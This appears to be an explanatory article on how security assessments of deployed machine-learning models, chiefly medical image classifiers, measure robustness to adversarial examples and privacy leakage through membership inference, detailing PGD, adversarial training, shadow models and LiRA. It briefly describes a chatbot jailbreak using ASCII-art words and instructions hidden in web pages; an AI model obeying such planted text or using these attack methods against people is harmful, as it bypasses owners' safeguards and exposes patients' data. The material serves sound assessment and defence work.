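# Why security assessments of deployed machine-learning models test for privacy leakage as well as accuracy under attack

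## What does a security assessment of a deployed model test for?

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules, and the fitted software is called a model. A deployed model is one that people outside the development team can use, either by querying it through an interface or by having a copy of it. In a security assessment, reviewers try to find out what a hostile person could do with that access.

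A security assessment of a deployed model tests for two kinds of failure. The first is wrong answers caused by an attacker who alters the inputs. Reviewers measure resistance to this as accuracy under attack, or robustness, which is the share of inputs the model still gets right after an attacker has altered them to cause errors. The second is privacy leakage, in which an attacker can learn about the people whose data went into the model by studying its answers or internals, without disrupting how it works. For a long time researchers judged models mostly on how often they were right. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) links the newer goals of robustness and privacy to the spread of models into settings where security and privacy matter.

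### An X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, on chest X-rays. A doctor uploads an image and gets back "78% chance of pneumonia". The developers built the classifier from training data, in this case thousands of old X-rays, each paired with the diagnosis that doctors had settled on. During training, a computer repeatedly ran those images through the classifier, each time making small changes to its parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output, to bring its answers closer to the recorded diagnoses. The finished classifier doesn't include the X-ray files, but its parameters depend on them.

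The 78% is a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Developers use such scores to calculate a measure of error called the loss, usually by taking the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. If the patient does have pneumonia, a score of 78% means a loss of about 0.25, and a score of 99% means a loss of about 0.01. Training lowers the loss on the training images, but the loss may not fall as far on other patients' images.

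A model has overfitted when it performs much better on its training records than on new ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) measures overfitting as the average loss on new records from the same population minus the average loss on the training records. If an X-ray classifier's loss averages 0.05 on its training images and 0.30 on new ones, the gap is 0.25. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK, describes an overfitted model as "almost remembering particular examples" and says the usual causes are too few examples or too many features. With a wide gap, new patients get worse diagnoses than the training results would suggest. The privacy of patients whose X-rays were used in training is also at risk, because an unusually low loss on a record suggests that it was in the training data.

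Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is enough to make this possible, but also that it isn't necessary. The second proof is rather artificial, because it uses a sabotaged training algorithm that an honest developer would not choose. Models trained this way do nearly as well on new data as normally trained ones, but their ordinary answers reveal exactly which records they were trained on.

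Better evidence about honest training comes from *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026). Knolle, Menten and colleagues trained 200 models on electrocardiograms, chest radiographs or health records, using a random half of the patients each time and settings chosen for the best performance on unseen data. Each patient's earlier records were therefore in the training data for about 100 models and not for the other 100 or so. The researchers compared the two groups' predictions on the same patient's later records, which no model had trained on. The shifts were small on average, but for some records the predicted probability moved by more than 70 percentage points. When the researchers split the models at random instead, no record showed a significant difference. The share of records with a significant shift varied a lot by type of model. With a random forest, a common method for tabular hospital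 data, it was 2.25% for later records and 93.53% for training records. A prediction shown to a doctor can therefore depend on both the patient's condition and whether their earlier records were in the training data.

### Security goals, carried over to models

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system: integrity (it does what it should), availability (people can use it when they need it) and confidentiality (its secrets stay secret). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on models by the same three properties. It calls confidentiality "privacy", as is usual in the field, and the term covers secrets about the model as well as about people.

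| Goal | Attacks on predictive models | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Evasion, poisoning | An altered image of an infected lung comes back as healthy |
| Availability | Poisoning, inputs that eat up computing time | Scores arrive too late, or are useless |
| Privacy | Membership inference, attribute inference, data reconstruction, property inference, model extraction | An outsider learns that a named person's X-ray was in the training data, or copies the classifier |

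In an evasion attack, someone alters an input while the model is in use, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, someone plants crafted or mislabelled records in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Poisoning happens mainly before deployment, so a test of the deployed model may detect its effects but comes too late to prevent it.

The privacy row covers several kinds of secret. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and attribute inference tries to determine an unknown detail about one person. Property inference targets facts about the whole dataset, such as the fraction of patients with a certain condition. In model extraction, the attacker targets the owner's work, using the model's answers to copy it or to learn its parameters or architecture.

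For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues keep the three goals and add a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the model will produce. Privacy expands to cover whatever the model can reach while it answers, such as a company's document store. The categories also overlap more than they do for a predictive model like the X-ray classifier, for which Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only under integrity and membership inference only under privacy. With a generative model, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, and they list this attack under availability, integrity and privacy. The next edition of the taxonomy is out in draft as Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, meaning models that carry out tasks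 with software tools, and is taking comments until 18 December 2026.

### What the attacker can reach

A reviewer can only test a model against a specified kind of attacker. MIT's lecture *Data Privacy and Security* explains that a claim of security needs a goal (what must not happen) and a threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can do). The system is secure only if no attacker who fits the threat model could violate the goal. Reviewers can't try every possible attacker, so in practice they attack the system as hard as they can and see whether any attack succeeds.

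The attacker's level of access matters most in these tests. With black-box access, an attacker can only send queries and read the answers, like a doctor using a hospital's upload page. With white-box access, the attacker can also read the model's parameters, as anyone can who downloads a copy. Grey-box access is anything in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and say that white-box tests are meant to show how a system holds up in the worst case.

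The definitions of a white-box attacker differ slightly, and the difference matters for privacy tests. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in what the attacker knows. That is reasonable for an evasion test, but in a membership inference test, an attacker with the training data would already know which records were used. The ICO's definition, which gives the attacker full access to the model but not the training data, suits privacy tests better. The ICO also warns that some types of model, such as k-nearest neighbours, store raw training records by design. If a hospital shares such a model trained on patient records, the recipient gets those records without needing an attack.

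MIT's lecture works through a case close to ours, a hospital that publishes a model for predicting which patients will need intensive care. The hospital might assume that an attacker has the model's parameters, has similar medical data from elsewhere and knows roughly how old the patients are, but cannot break into its servers or get partly trained copies of the model. Those assumptions suit a privacy test, but an evasion test would need different ones, above all about whether the attacker can change an image before it reaches the classifier. A membership attacker does not have to change anything, but does need a record of the person in question, access to the model, and computers running models built on similar data, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026).

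### Why passing one test says little about the other

The upload page accepts an X-ray and returns a score. An attacker can alter the X-ray to make the model score it wrongly, or use the scores to infer private information, so the page exposes the hospital to evasion and privacy attacks.

Wrong diagnoses and privacy leaks harm different people. A tampered image wrongly classified as healthy harms the patient being diagnosed, while scores that reveal who was in the training data harm former patients, who may never use the classifier or hear of it. A count of wrong diagnoses would not include this second harm. TUM gives a hypothetical case in which a cancer patient allows researchers to use her data, recovers, and years later pays more for supplementary insurance because the insurer has learned that her records were used to train a tumour model.

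The harm this causes depends on what membership reveals. The ICO considers the risk lower when the training data covers a large number of people from the general population, but says it could be serious when everyone in the data has a condition such as HIV or dementia. Membership in our classifier's training data reveals that someone had a chest X-ray at this hospital. If the developers had used only tuberculosis patients, it would reveal that the person had been diagnosed with tuberculosis.

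Suppose the classifier is perfectly robust and gives the right diagnosis for every X-ray, however an attacker alters it. Its accuracy under attack is 100%, because that measure counts only whether the answer is right. Suppose also that it is 99% confident about people in its training data and 85% confident about everyone else. Anyone with a person's X-ray could then tell from the confidence score whether that person was in the training data. These numbers are invented, but real models can be both robust and leaky. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the models that were more robust to altered inputs tended to reveal more of their training images. Conversely, a classifier whose training patients are already publicly known has no membership to hide, but altering a few pixels might still change its diagnosis.

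Passwords and encryption protect the hospital's archive of X-rays, but they don't stop the leak, because it comes through the answers the system is meant to give. The ICO points out that a provider's own authorised customers can carry out these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that even when developers use cryptography to keep the data hidden throughout training, the finished model can still leak once people query it.

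Restricting the answers helps a bit more. The ICO's audit checklist, *Information security and integrity*, includes a cap on how many queries one person can make in a given time. This slows down anyone who needs thousands of answers, but the simplest membership attack needs only the score for one record. Hiding the confidence score removes the most convenient signal, but the doctor has a legitimate use for knowing whether the classifier's confidence is 51% or 99%. Vassilev and colleagues also cite membership attacks that need only the predicted label.

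Some auditors test for both privacy leakage and accuracy under attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) uses an audit for clinical prediction models that covers two kinds of attack on accuracy, membership inference (a form of privacy leakage), and whether the model's stated probabilities match real outcomes. The audit combines the four results into one weighted score. A single score is convenient, but it lets a strong result on altered inputs make up for a weak one on leakage, even though the people harmed by leakage are not the ones who benefit from accuracy on altered inputs. Eniolade takes the weights as given and does not claim that they have been independently validated.

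### Counting an attack's successes

Privacy leakage needs its own measure because accuracy doesn't show how much a model reveals about its training data. Suppose a reviewer has X-rays from ten people who all had pneumonia, five from the training data and five from outside it, and uses the classifier's confidence in pneumonia to guess whether each X-ray was in the training data.

| | Confidence scores |
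|---|---|
| In the training data | 99%, 95%, 90%, 78%, 60% |
| Not in the training data | 93%, 80%, 70%, 55%, 50% |

The reviewer calls everyone above 85% a member. That catches three of the five real members, so the true-positive rate is 60%. It also wrongly includes one of the five outsiders, so the false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the cut-off to 94% lowers the true-positive rate to 40% and the false-positive rate to zero.

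The area under the curve (AUC) summarises an attack's performance across every possible cut-off in one number. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Here, the member scores higher in 19 of the 25 possible member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

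But a single summary score can hide how often an attacker's accusations are wrong. Yeom and colleagues score an attack by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which is 40 points at either cut-off above. Yet the attacker makes no false accusations at the 94% cut-off, while one accusation in four is wrong at 85%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

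They found the same problem when they tested a simple attack on a real image classifier. The attack, which guessed that images with low loss were in the training data, was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The membership component of Eniolade's audit uses average attack accuracy, so a model could score well on it and still completely expose a handful of patients.

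TUM reports that researchers who attacked models built on seven medical datasets failed on much of the data, but linked some patients to the models with almost 100% certainty. The attacks worked especially well on people from groups underrepresented in the training data.

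## How is accuracy under attack measured, and what does the measurement miss?

A reviewer measures accuracy under attack by attacking the model. They take inputs with known right answers, search for a small change to each one that makes the model answer wrongly, and count the inputs for which they find no such change. Trying changes at random would miss too many failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker can work out how to build a failing input.

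### Searching for the worst change

An evasion attack uses the same kind of calculation as training, but in reverse, as Cavallaro and De Cristofaro explain: the parameters stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

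Here x is the original X-ray, y the correct diagnosis, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and δ the change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. It usually limits the change to each pixel, $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$, so that no pixel gets brighter or darker by more than ε. On a scale from 0 to 255, a bound of 4/255 lets each pixel move by up to four brightness levels. The bound is meant to keep the correct diagnosis the same. Without it, the attacker could paste in a healthy person's lungs, and "healthy" would then be the correct diagnosis.

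The standard way to attack this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the original X-ray plus a small random change within the bound.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any pixel that has gone past the bound back to it. This is the "projection".
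5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then try again from a new random start.

In symbols, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where sgn keeps only the direction of the gradient and Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, the bound is four levels and the step is one level. If brightening keeps raising the loss, the pixel goes to 101, 102, 103 and 104, and then stays there. One pixel at 104 makes no difference to a diagnosis, but tens of thousands of pixels all moving in the most damaging direction can.

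PGD may not find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but accepted that a much worse change could exist where they had not searched.

Some attacks search for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer. Reviewers can then report the typical size of that change instead of accuracy.

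### From attacks to a score

Suppose a reviewer tests our X-ray classifier on 1,000 scans. It reads 900 of the unaltered scans correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The reviewer then runs two attacks on those 900 scans. Each attack causes 200 misreadings, and 120 scans are misread under both, so at least one attack succeeds on 280 scans. The classifier reads the other 620 correctly under both attacks. Its accuracy under attack, which papers usually call robust accuracy, is 620 out of 1,000, or 62%. The attack success rate is 280 out of 900, or 31%.

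Either attack alone would have given a robust accuracy of 70%. The combined figure is better because a real attacker needs only one method that works on a given scan. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each input before averaging. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses the AutoAttack package, which combines white-box and black-box methods. AutoAttack runs four attacks and has become the standard benchmark, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025).

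A robust accuracy of 62% means little without the bound on how much the attacker can change each input. The same model would score 90% with a bound of zero and should score zero with no bound. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends plotting attack success against the bound, partly as a check on the attack. If success does not rise as the bound grows, the attack is most likely faulty.

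The score also counts all errors equally. The 280 broken scans might be infected lungs that the classifier now labels healthy, or healthy lungs that it labels infected, and a hospital may care much more about the first. A reviewer can test for one kind of error separately by running a targeted attack, which pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer.

### Adversarial training

The best-established defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training process. At each step, the developers' software alters the training images to raise the loss, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a contest between two optimisations:

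$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem described earlier, and the outer part is ordinary training on whatever the attacker produces. E means the average over the data. A model trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks tried.

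Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training, because each step includes an attack, and it often lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the gap has narrowed with the newest robust models but is still substantial, especially on harder datasets. In a hospital, lower clean accuracy would affect every patient, while only patients whose scans someone had altered would benefit from the added robustness. Carlini and colleagues say that where attacks are very unlikely and their consequences mild, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

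The protection is also specific to the kind of attack used in training, so a model trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail against other kinds of change. If the reviewer tests with the same attack the developers trained against, the score will probably be too high.

### Why the score is an upper bound

Many defences looked strong until someone attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical proof of this. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Some first cleaned up the image with a step that PGD could not calculate a gradient through. PGD then had no direction to follow, but changes to the image that would fool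 the model still existed.

To get round this, the researchers ran the defended model as normal but calculated the gradient as if the clean-up step left the image unchanged. Such a step is supposed to alter the image only slightly, so this approximation was close enough to guide the attack. Where a defence altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They completely broke six of the seven defences that hid gradients, reducing four to 0% accuracy, and partly broke the seventh. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of two defences that did not rely on hiding gradients, kept an accuracy of 47%.

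Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are attacks redesigned to suit a particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then used existing techniques to break all 13 of the published defences they examined, most of which had passed such a test. The original testers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how the new defence might fail. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which limits what an automated package like AutoAttack can establish. RobustBench's maintainers accept this and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks on its models.

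*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for altered radiology images and lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among its strengths. But Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences whose designers had also tried and failed to break them, so an outside team's failure to break the detector would be better evidence that it is robust.

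A robustness score is an upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack. The reviewer removes a scan from the list only after finding a change that fools the model, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Our classifier's true accuracy under the worst allowed changes is therefore 62% or less, and a better attack could lower the measured figure.

Certified robustness gives a lower bound instead, by proving that no allowed change can alter the answer for a particular input. One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a reviewer can prove, with a small chance of sampling error, that no change below a certain overall size could overturn it. If the reviewer could certify correct answers for 450 of the 1,000 scans, using the same model and the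 same bound, the model's true accuracy under attack would lie between 45% and 62%.

Certificates are less common than attack-based scores because they are harder to get. NIST (2025) notes that smoothing lowers accuracy and usually certifies only some of the test inputs, and that formal verification, which checks a model's behaviour by logical proof, takes a lot of computation. A certificate also applies only to the scans tested, not to the next patient's scan.

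### Results on medical images

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues gave an early warning in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They built three classifiers modelled on the leading medical systems of the time and attacked them in two ways. The first was PGD, with 20 rounds and changes too small for a person to notice. The second was an adversarial patch, a visible sticker-like image designed to work on any picture. As a control, they tried patches cut from ordinary medical images. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

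| Input | Diabetic eye disease (retina photographs) | Collapsed lung (chest X-rays) | Melanoma (skin photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, built on another model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, built on another model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

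Under white-box PGD, the classifiers gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%, so a doctor could not have used the confidence score to spot the problem. Finlayson and two of the co-authors repeated the warning for a wider readership in *Science* in 2019. However, the classifiers had no defences, so the results show how badly an unprotected classifier can fail rather than how a well-protected product would perform.

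Later work shows that defences help. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tests models on five sets of medical images, using AutoAttack with a perturbation bound of 4/255. Models that relied on "nonrobust features", patterns that help with diagnosis but can be disrupted by tiny changes, fell to 0% accuracy. Adversarially trained models scored between 57% and 74% under attack. Their accuracy on chest X-rays for pneumonia, averaged over the two classes, fell from 83.7% on clean images to 73.9% under attack. On tissue slides the drop was almost twice as large, from 76.1% to 57.5%.

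The amount of performance lost to adversarial training also varies. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), the training cut the success rate of one type of attack to 7% with no loss of performance. However, the model only had to find faint objects in scans of a phantom, an artificial stand-in for a patient, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report 58% fewer successful attacks on skin images but a 12% drop in clean accuracy. Their evidence is weak because the attack they describe in their methods is poisoning, not evasion.

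The PGD and AutoAttack figures above are all for attacks that make small changes to pixels. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) instead used an image generator to redraw each X-ray, guided by a text prompt, and tuned one placeholder word in the prompt until the redrawn image fooled the classifier. The redrawn image can differ from the original by more than a pixel bound would allow and still look like an ordinary X-ray.

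The classifiers were scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a scan with the disease above one without it. When they looked only for a partly collapsed lung, the attack cut their AUC to between 0.39 and 0.56, about as good as guessing. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images. When the classifiers had to look for many diseases at once, that share fell to 73.8%. In the other quarter or so, the alteration also changed what a clinician saw, so the classifier's new answer was not clearly a mistake.

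A good score when attacks can change pixels only within a set limit does not guarantee robustness to realistic changes. Carlini and colleagues argue that a bad score is more informative, since a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

### Attacks built on a different model

PGD needs the model's parameters, which a hospital's upload page does not provide. An outsider can instead estimate the gradient by sending slightly different images and comparing the scores. NIST says that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

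The attacker may not need to query the model. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one model also fools another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses "surrogate" for the model on which the attacker builds the attack and "target" for the model they want to fool. A surrogate can be a public model, one the attacker has trained, or a copy made from the target's outputs. In the results of Finlayson and colleagues, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target but was trained separately. They warned that medicine might be especially exposed because most of its image classifiers came from the same few designs.

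Attacks transfer less well between models of different designs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) tests attacks on general-purpose image classifiers. A basic attack built on four convolutional networks, the older standard design, fooled those four at least 99% of the time. It fooled two transformers, a newer design, 32% and 65% of the time.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report much higher figures for medical images. They tested seven models on four datasets and found average transfer rates of 72–82% between convolutional networks and 91–93% between transformers. But the models had been trained only on ordinary photographs. They also counted every wrong answer after an attack as a success, which would include scans the model got wrong before the attack. That may be why the success rate barely changed when they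 made the bound 16 times larger. They conclude that the size of a change has little effect on whether the attack works. By the standards of the 2019 guide, the flat result is a reason to doubt the test, so these rates are weak evidence about attacks on real hospital models.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a real attacker might have a surrogate model closer to the target. Carlini and colleagues advise using the most similar surrogate available.

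### When the answer or the input is not so simple

Some models output an outline rather than a label. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, attacked a model that outlines lumps in the thyroid, partly by adding noise around the edges of the lump. They scored the model from 0 to 1 by how well its outline overlapped with the correct one, and it averaged 0.76 before any attack.

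The test needs bigger changes for language models, because the altered input is a prompt. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word like "pneumonia" by a similarly small amount. The attack has to swap, add or rearrange words or characters, so PGD doesn't apply directly. Limiting the size of the change doesn't work well either, because adding "no" before "chest pain" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning, while rewriting a whole referral letter may leave the meaning intact. The reviewer must instead require that the meaning stay the same, and somebody has to judge whether it has.

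Judging the answers is also harder, because a paragraph of medical advice can be partly right. Testers often check whether rewording a prompt gets around a chatbot's restrictions. NIST describes an attack in which people drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Chatbots that refused the prompt with the plain word gave out the harmful information when the word was drawn.

Some medical models take both text and images, and a test that alters only the images does not cover attacks on the text. *Secure yet fragile* uses an image-only test for hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital holds a copy of the model, so an attacker who takes over one hospital's machine gets white-box access and can alter images within the usual kind of bound.

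### What the score leaves out

Robust accuracy measures only whether answers are right or wrong, so it misses the differences in confidence that membership inference exploits. It also does not measure changes in how much a model leaks, which adversarial training can itself cause.

Standard robustness tests also fail to detect privacy leakage because they use only scans from outside the training data. Reviewers choose these scans to see how the model will do on new patients. To detect leakage, they would also have to test the model on scans it learned from and compare the two sets of answers.

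## How can a model's answers reveal whose records trained it?

Membership inference works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones. An attacker who has a copy of someone's X-ray has to judge whether the classifier's confidence score is more typical of a training patient or a new one.

Researchers measure these attacks with a game. A tester trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or one from the same population that was not in the training data. The attacker gets the record, its correct label and access to the model, and has to guess whether the record was in the training data. Over many rounds, the guesses give a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate.

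*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes membership inference attacks as the main tool for measuring how much a model leaks in practice, partly because their success rate limits how well other privacy attacks can work. An attacker who can't tell whether a record was in the training data is unlikely to recover its contents from the model.

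### When membership is a secret

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Anyone who can tell that a person's records were used to train the model learns that the person had cancer, whereas learning that someone is in a general-population dataset may reveal very little.

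A model can also reveal things about people who were never in its training data. If it has learned a link between a visible feature and a disease, anyone can use that link to infer that a person with the feature is more likely to have the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, argue that the developer of a useful model can't prevent this, because the link holds for the whole population. They focus instead on the extra risk to people whose data is used for training, and use membership inference to measure it.

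*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that the usual game doesn't measure any real loss of privacy. If a model covers only people with lung cancer, everyone in the game has lung cancer, whether or not their records trained the model. Working out whose records the tester selected for training therefore reveals nothing new about anyone's health.

That is a fair criticism of the game, but a real attacker, such as an insurer, doesn't know beforehand whether a customer belongs to the population of lung cancer patients, and so would learn something new from membership. The harm depends on what the attacker's copy of the record already shows. A scan with a visible tumour reveals the diagnosis without any attack, while a routine blood test may not. A high score in the game therefore shows that an attacker could infer membership, but the reviewer still has to work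 out what membership would reveal.

### From pooled DNA to shadow models

Geneticists faced a similar problem before machine-learning researchers did. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to tell whether one person's DNA was in a mixture from many people. They looked at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each position, a person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, which is a frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers compared this with the variant's frequency in the mixture and in a reference population of similar ancestry:

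$$D = |Y - P| - |Y - M|$$

Y is the variant's frequency in the person's DNA, P is its frequency in the reference population, and M is its frequency in the mixture. Suppose the person has two copies, so Y is 1, while P is 0.500 and M is 0.502. D is then 0.002, which is small enough that it could easily be chance. But if the person's DNA is in the mixture, D tends to be positive across the whole genome, and its average is clearly above zero.

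The method detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. Homer and colleagues concluded that publishing only group statistics, such as how common each variant was, doesn't hide who took part in a genetic study.

Shokri and colleagues brought the question to machine learning. Their attacker can query a model but has no examples of its answers on known members (records in its training data) and non-members. The attacker therefore trains several imitations of the model, called shadow models, on similar data. Since the attacker chose the shadow models' training records, they know which records are members. They use the shadow models' answers to train another classifier to distinguish members from non-members, then apply it to the real model's answers.

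An attacker who has no data similar to the training data may be able to generate some by querying the real model. The attacker starts with a record of random values, changes a few at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the model's confidence. Records that the model classifies with high confidence should resemble the training data. Shokri and colleagues warn that this may not work for high-resolution images, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

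Researchers tested shadow models on discharge records from Texas hospitals. They used Google's commercial training service to build a model from 10,000 records that predicted which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone. Their attack correctly judged whether a record was in the training data over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For more than 20 of the procedures, over 85% of the records it labelled as training data were labelled correctly. However, the model had clearly overfitted, since it predicted the correct procedure for 66% of its training patients and only 51% of new ones. This made membership easier to detect than it would be with a model that generalized better.

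The loss attack of Yeom and colleagues needs no shadow models. It counts a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on that record falls below a fixed cut-off. Carlini and colleagues compared both methods with their own likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using models that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Guesses that were right | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
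|---|---|---|
| Loss cut-off | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with an attack classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The three attacks have similar overall accuracy, but only LiRA catches many members while making few false accusations.

A fixed confidence cut-off fails because confidence also depends on how easy a record is to classify. A clear X-ray of healthy lungs gets high confidence even from a classifier that wasn't trained on it, so the cut-off would wrongly label that patient a member of the training set. It could also miss a patient whose X-ray was in the training set but was confusing enough to get only moderate confidence.

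### The likelihood-ratio test

LiRA avoids this problem by comparing the score for an X-ray only with other models' scores for the same X-ray. It works as follows:

1. Gather X-rays similar to the hospital's.
2. Train many reference models (a later name for shadow models) on random samples of them, with the target patient's X-ray in half of the samples. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models in most of their tests.
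3. Get each reference model's confidence p in the correct diagnosis and convert it to a logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.
4. Fit one bell curve to the logits from models that learned from the X-ray, and another to the logits from models that did not.
5. Send the X-ray to the hospital's classifier and convert its confidence in the same way.
6. Divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

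The result is the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{in}, \sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2)}$$

Here s is the logit from the hospital's classifier, $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve, and μ and σ are each curve's mean and standard deviation. The attacker labels the patient a member if the ratio is above a chosen cut-off.

Confidence scores are converted to logits because the raw scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, where a bell curve fits them badly. On the logit scale, 50% becomes 0, 94% becomes 2.75 and 99.9% becomes 6.9.

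Suppose the hospital's classifier is 94% confident about each of two patients, which is a logit of 2.75. The first patient's X-ray is unusual. Reference models trained on it have a mean logit of 3.0, those trained without it have a mean of 1.0, and the standard deviation is 0.8 in both groups. A logit of 2.75 is therefore about 10 times as likely if the X-ray was in the hospital's training data. The second patient's X-ray is typical, so the means are closer, at 1.6 with it and 1.5 without it, and the standard deviations are the same. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the attacker learns almost nothing from the 94% confidence.

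To turn the ratio into a probability, the attacker also needs to know the starting probability of membership. In the game, this is 50%, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 91%. If only one in 100 people the attacker might check was in the training data, the same ratio raises the probability from 1% to roughly 10%.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows that no test can identify more members at the same false-positive rate than a likelihood-ratio test with the correct curves. A stronger attack than LiRA may still exist, because LiRA only estimates those curves and uses one confidence score instead of everything an attacker might learn about the model.

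### Attacks with one or two reference models

Training hundreds of models for each new target takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version of LiRA, in which the attacker trains all the reference models in advance, without the target's record. The attacker then checks whether the classifier's confidence on that record is unusually high compared with the reference models' confidence.

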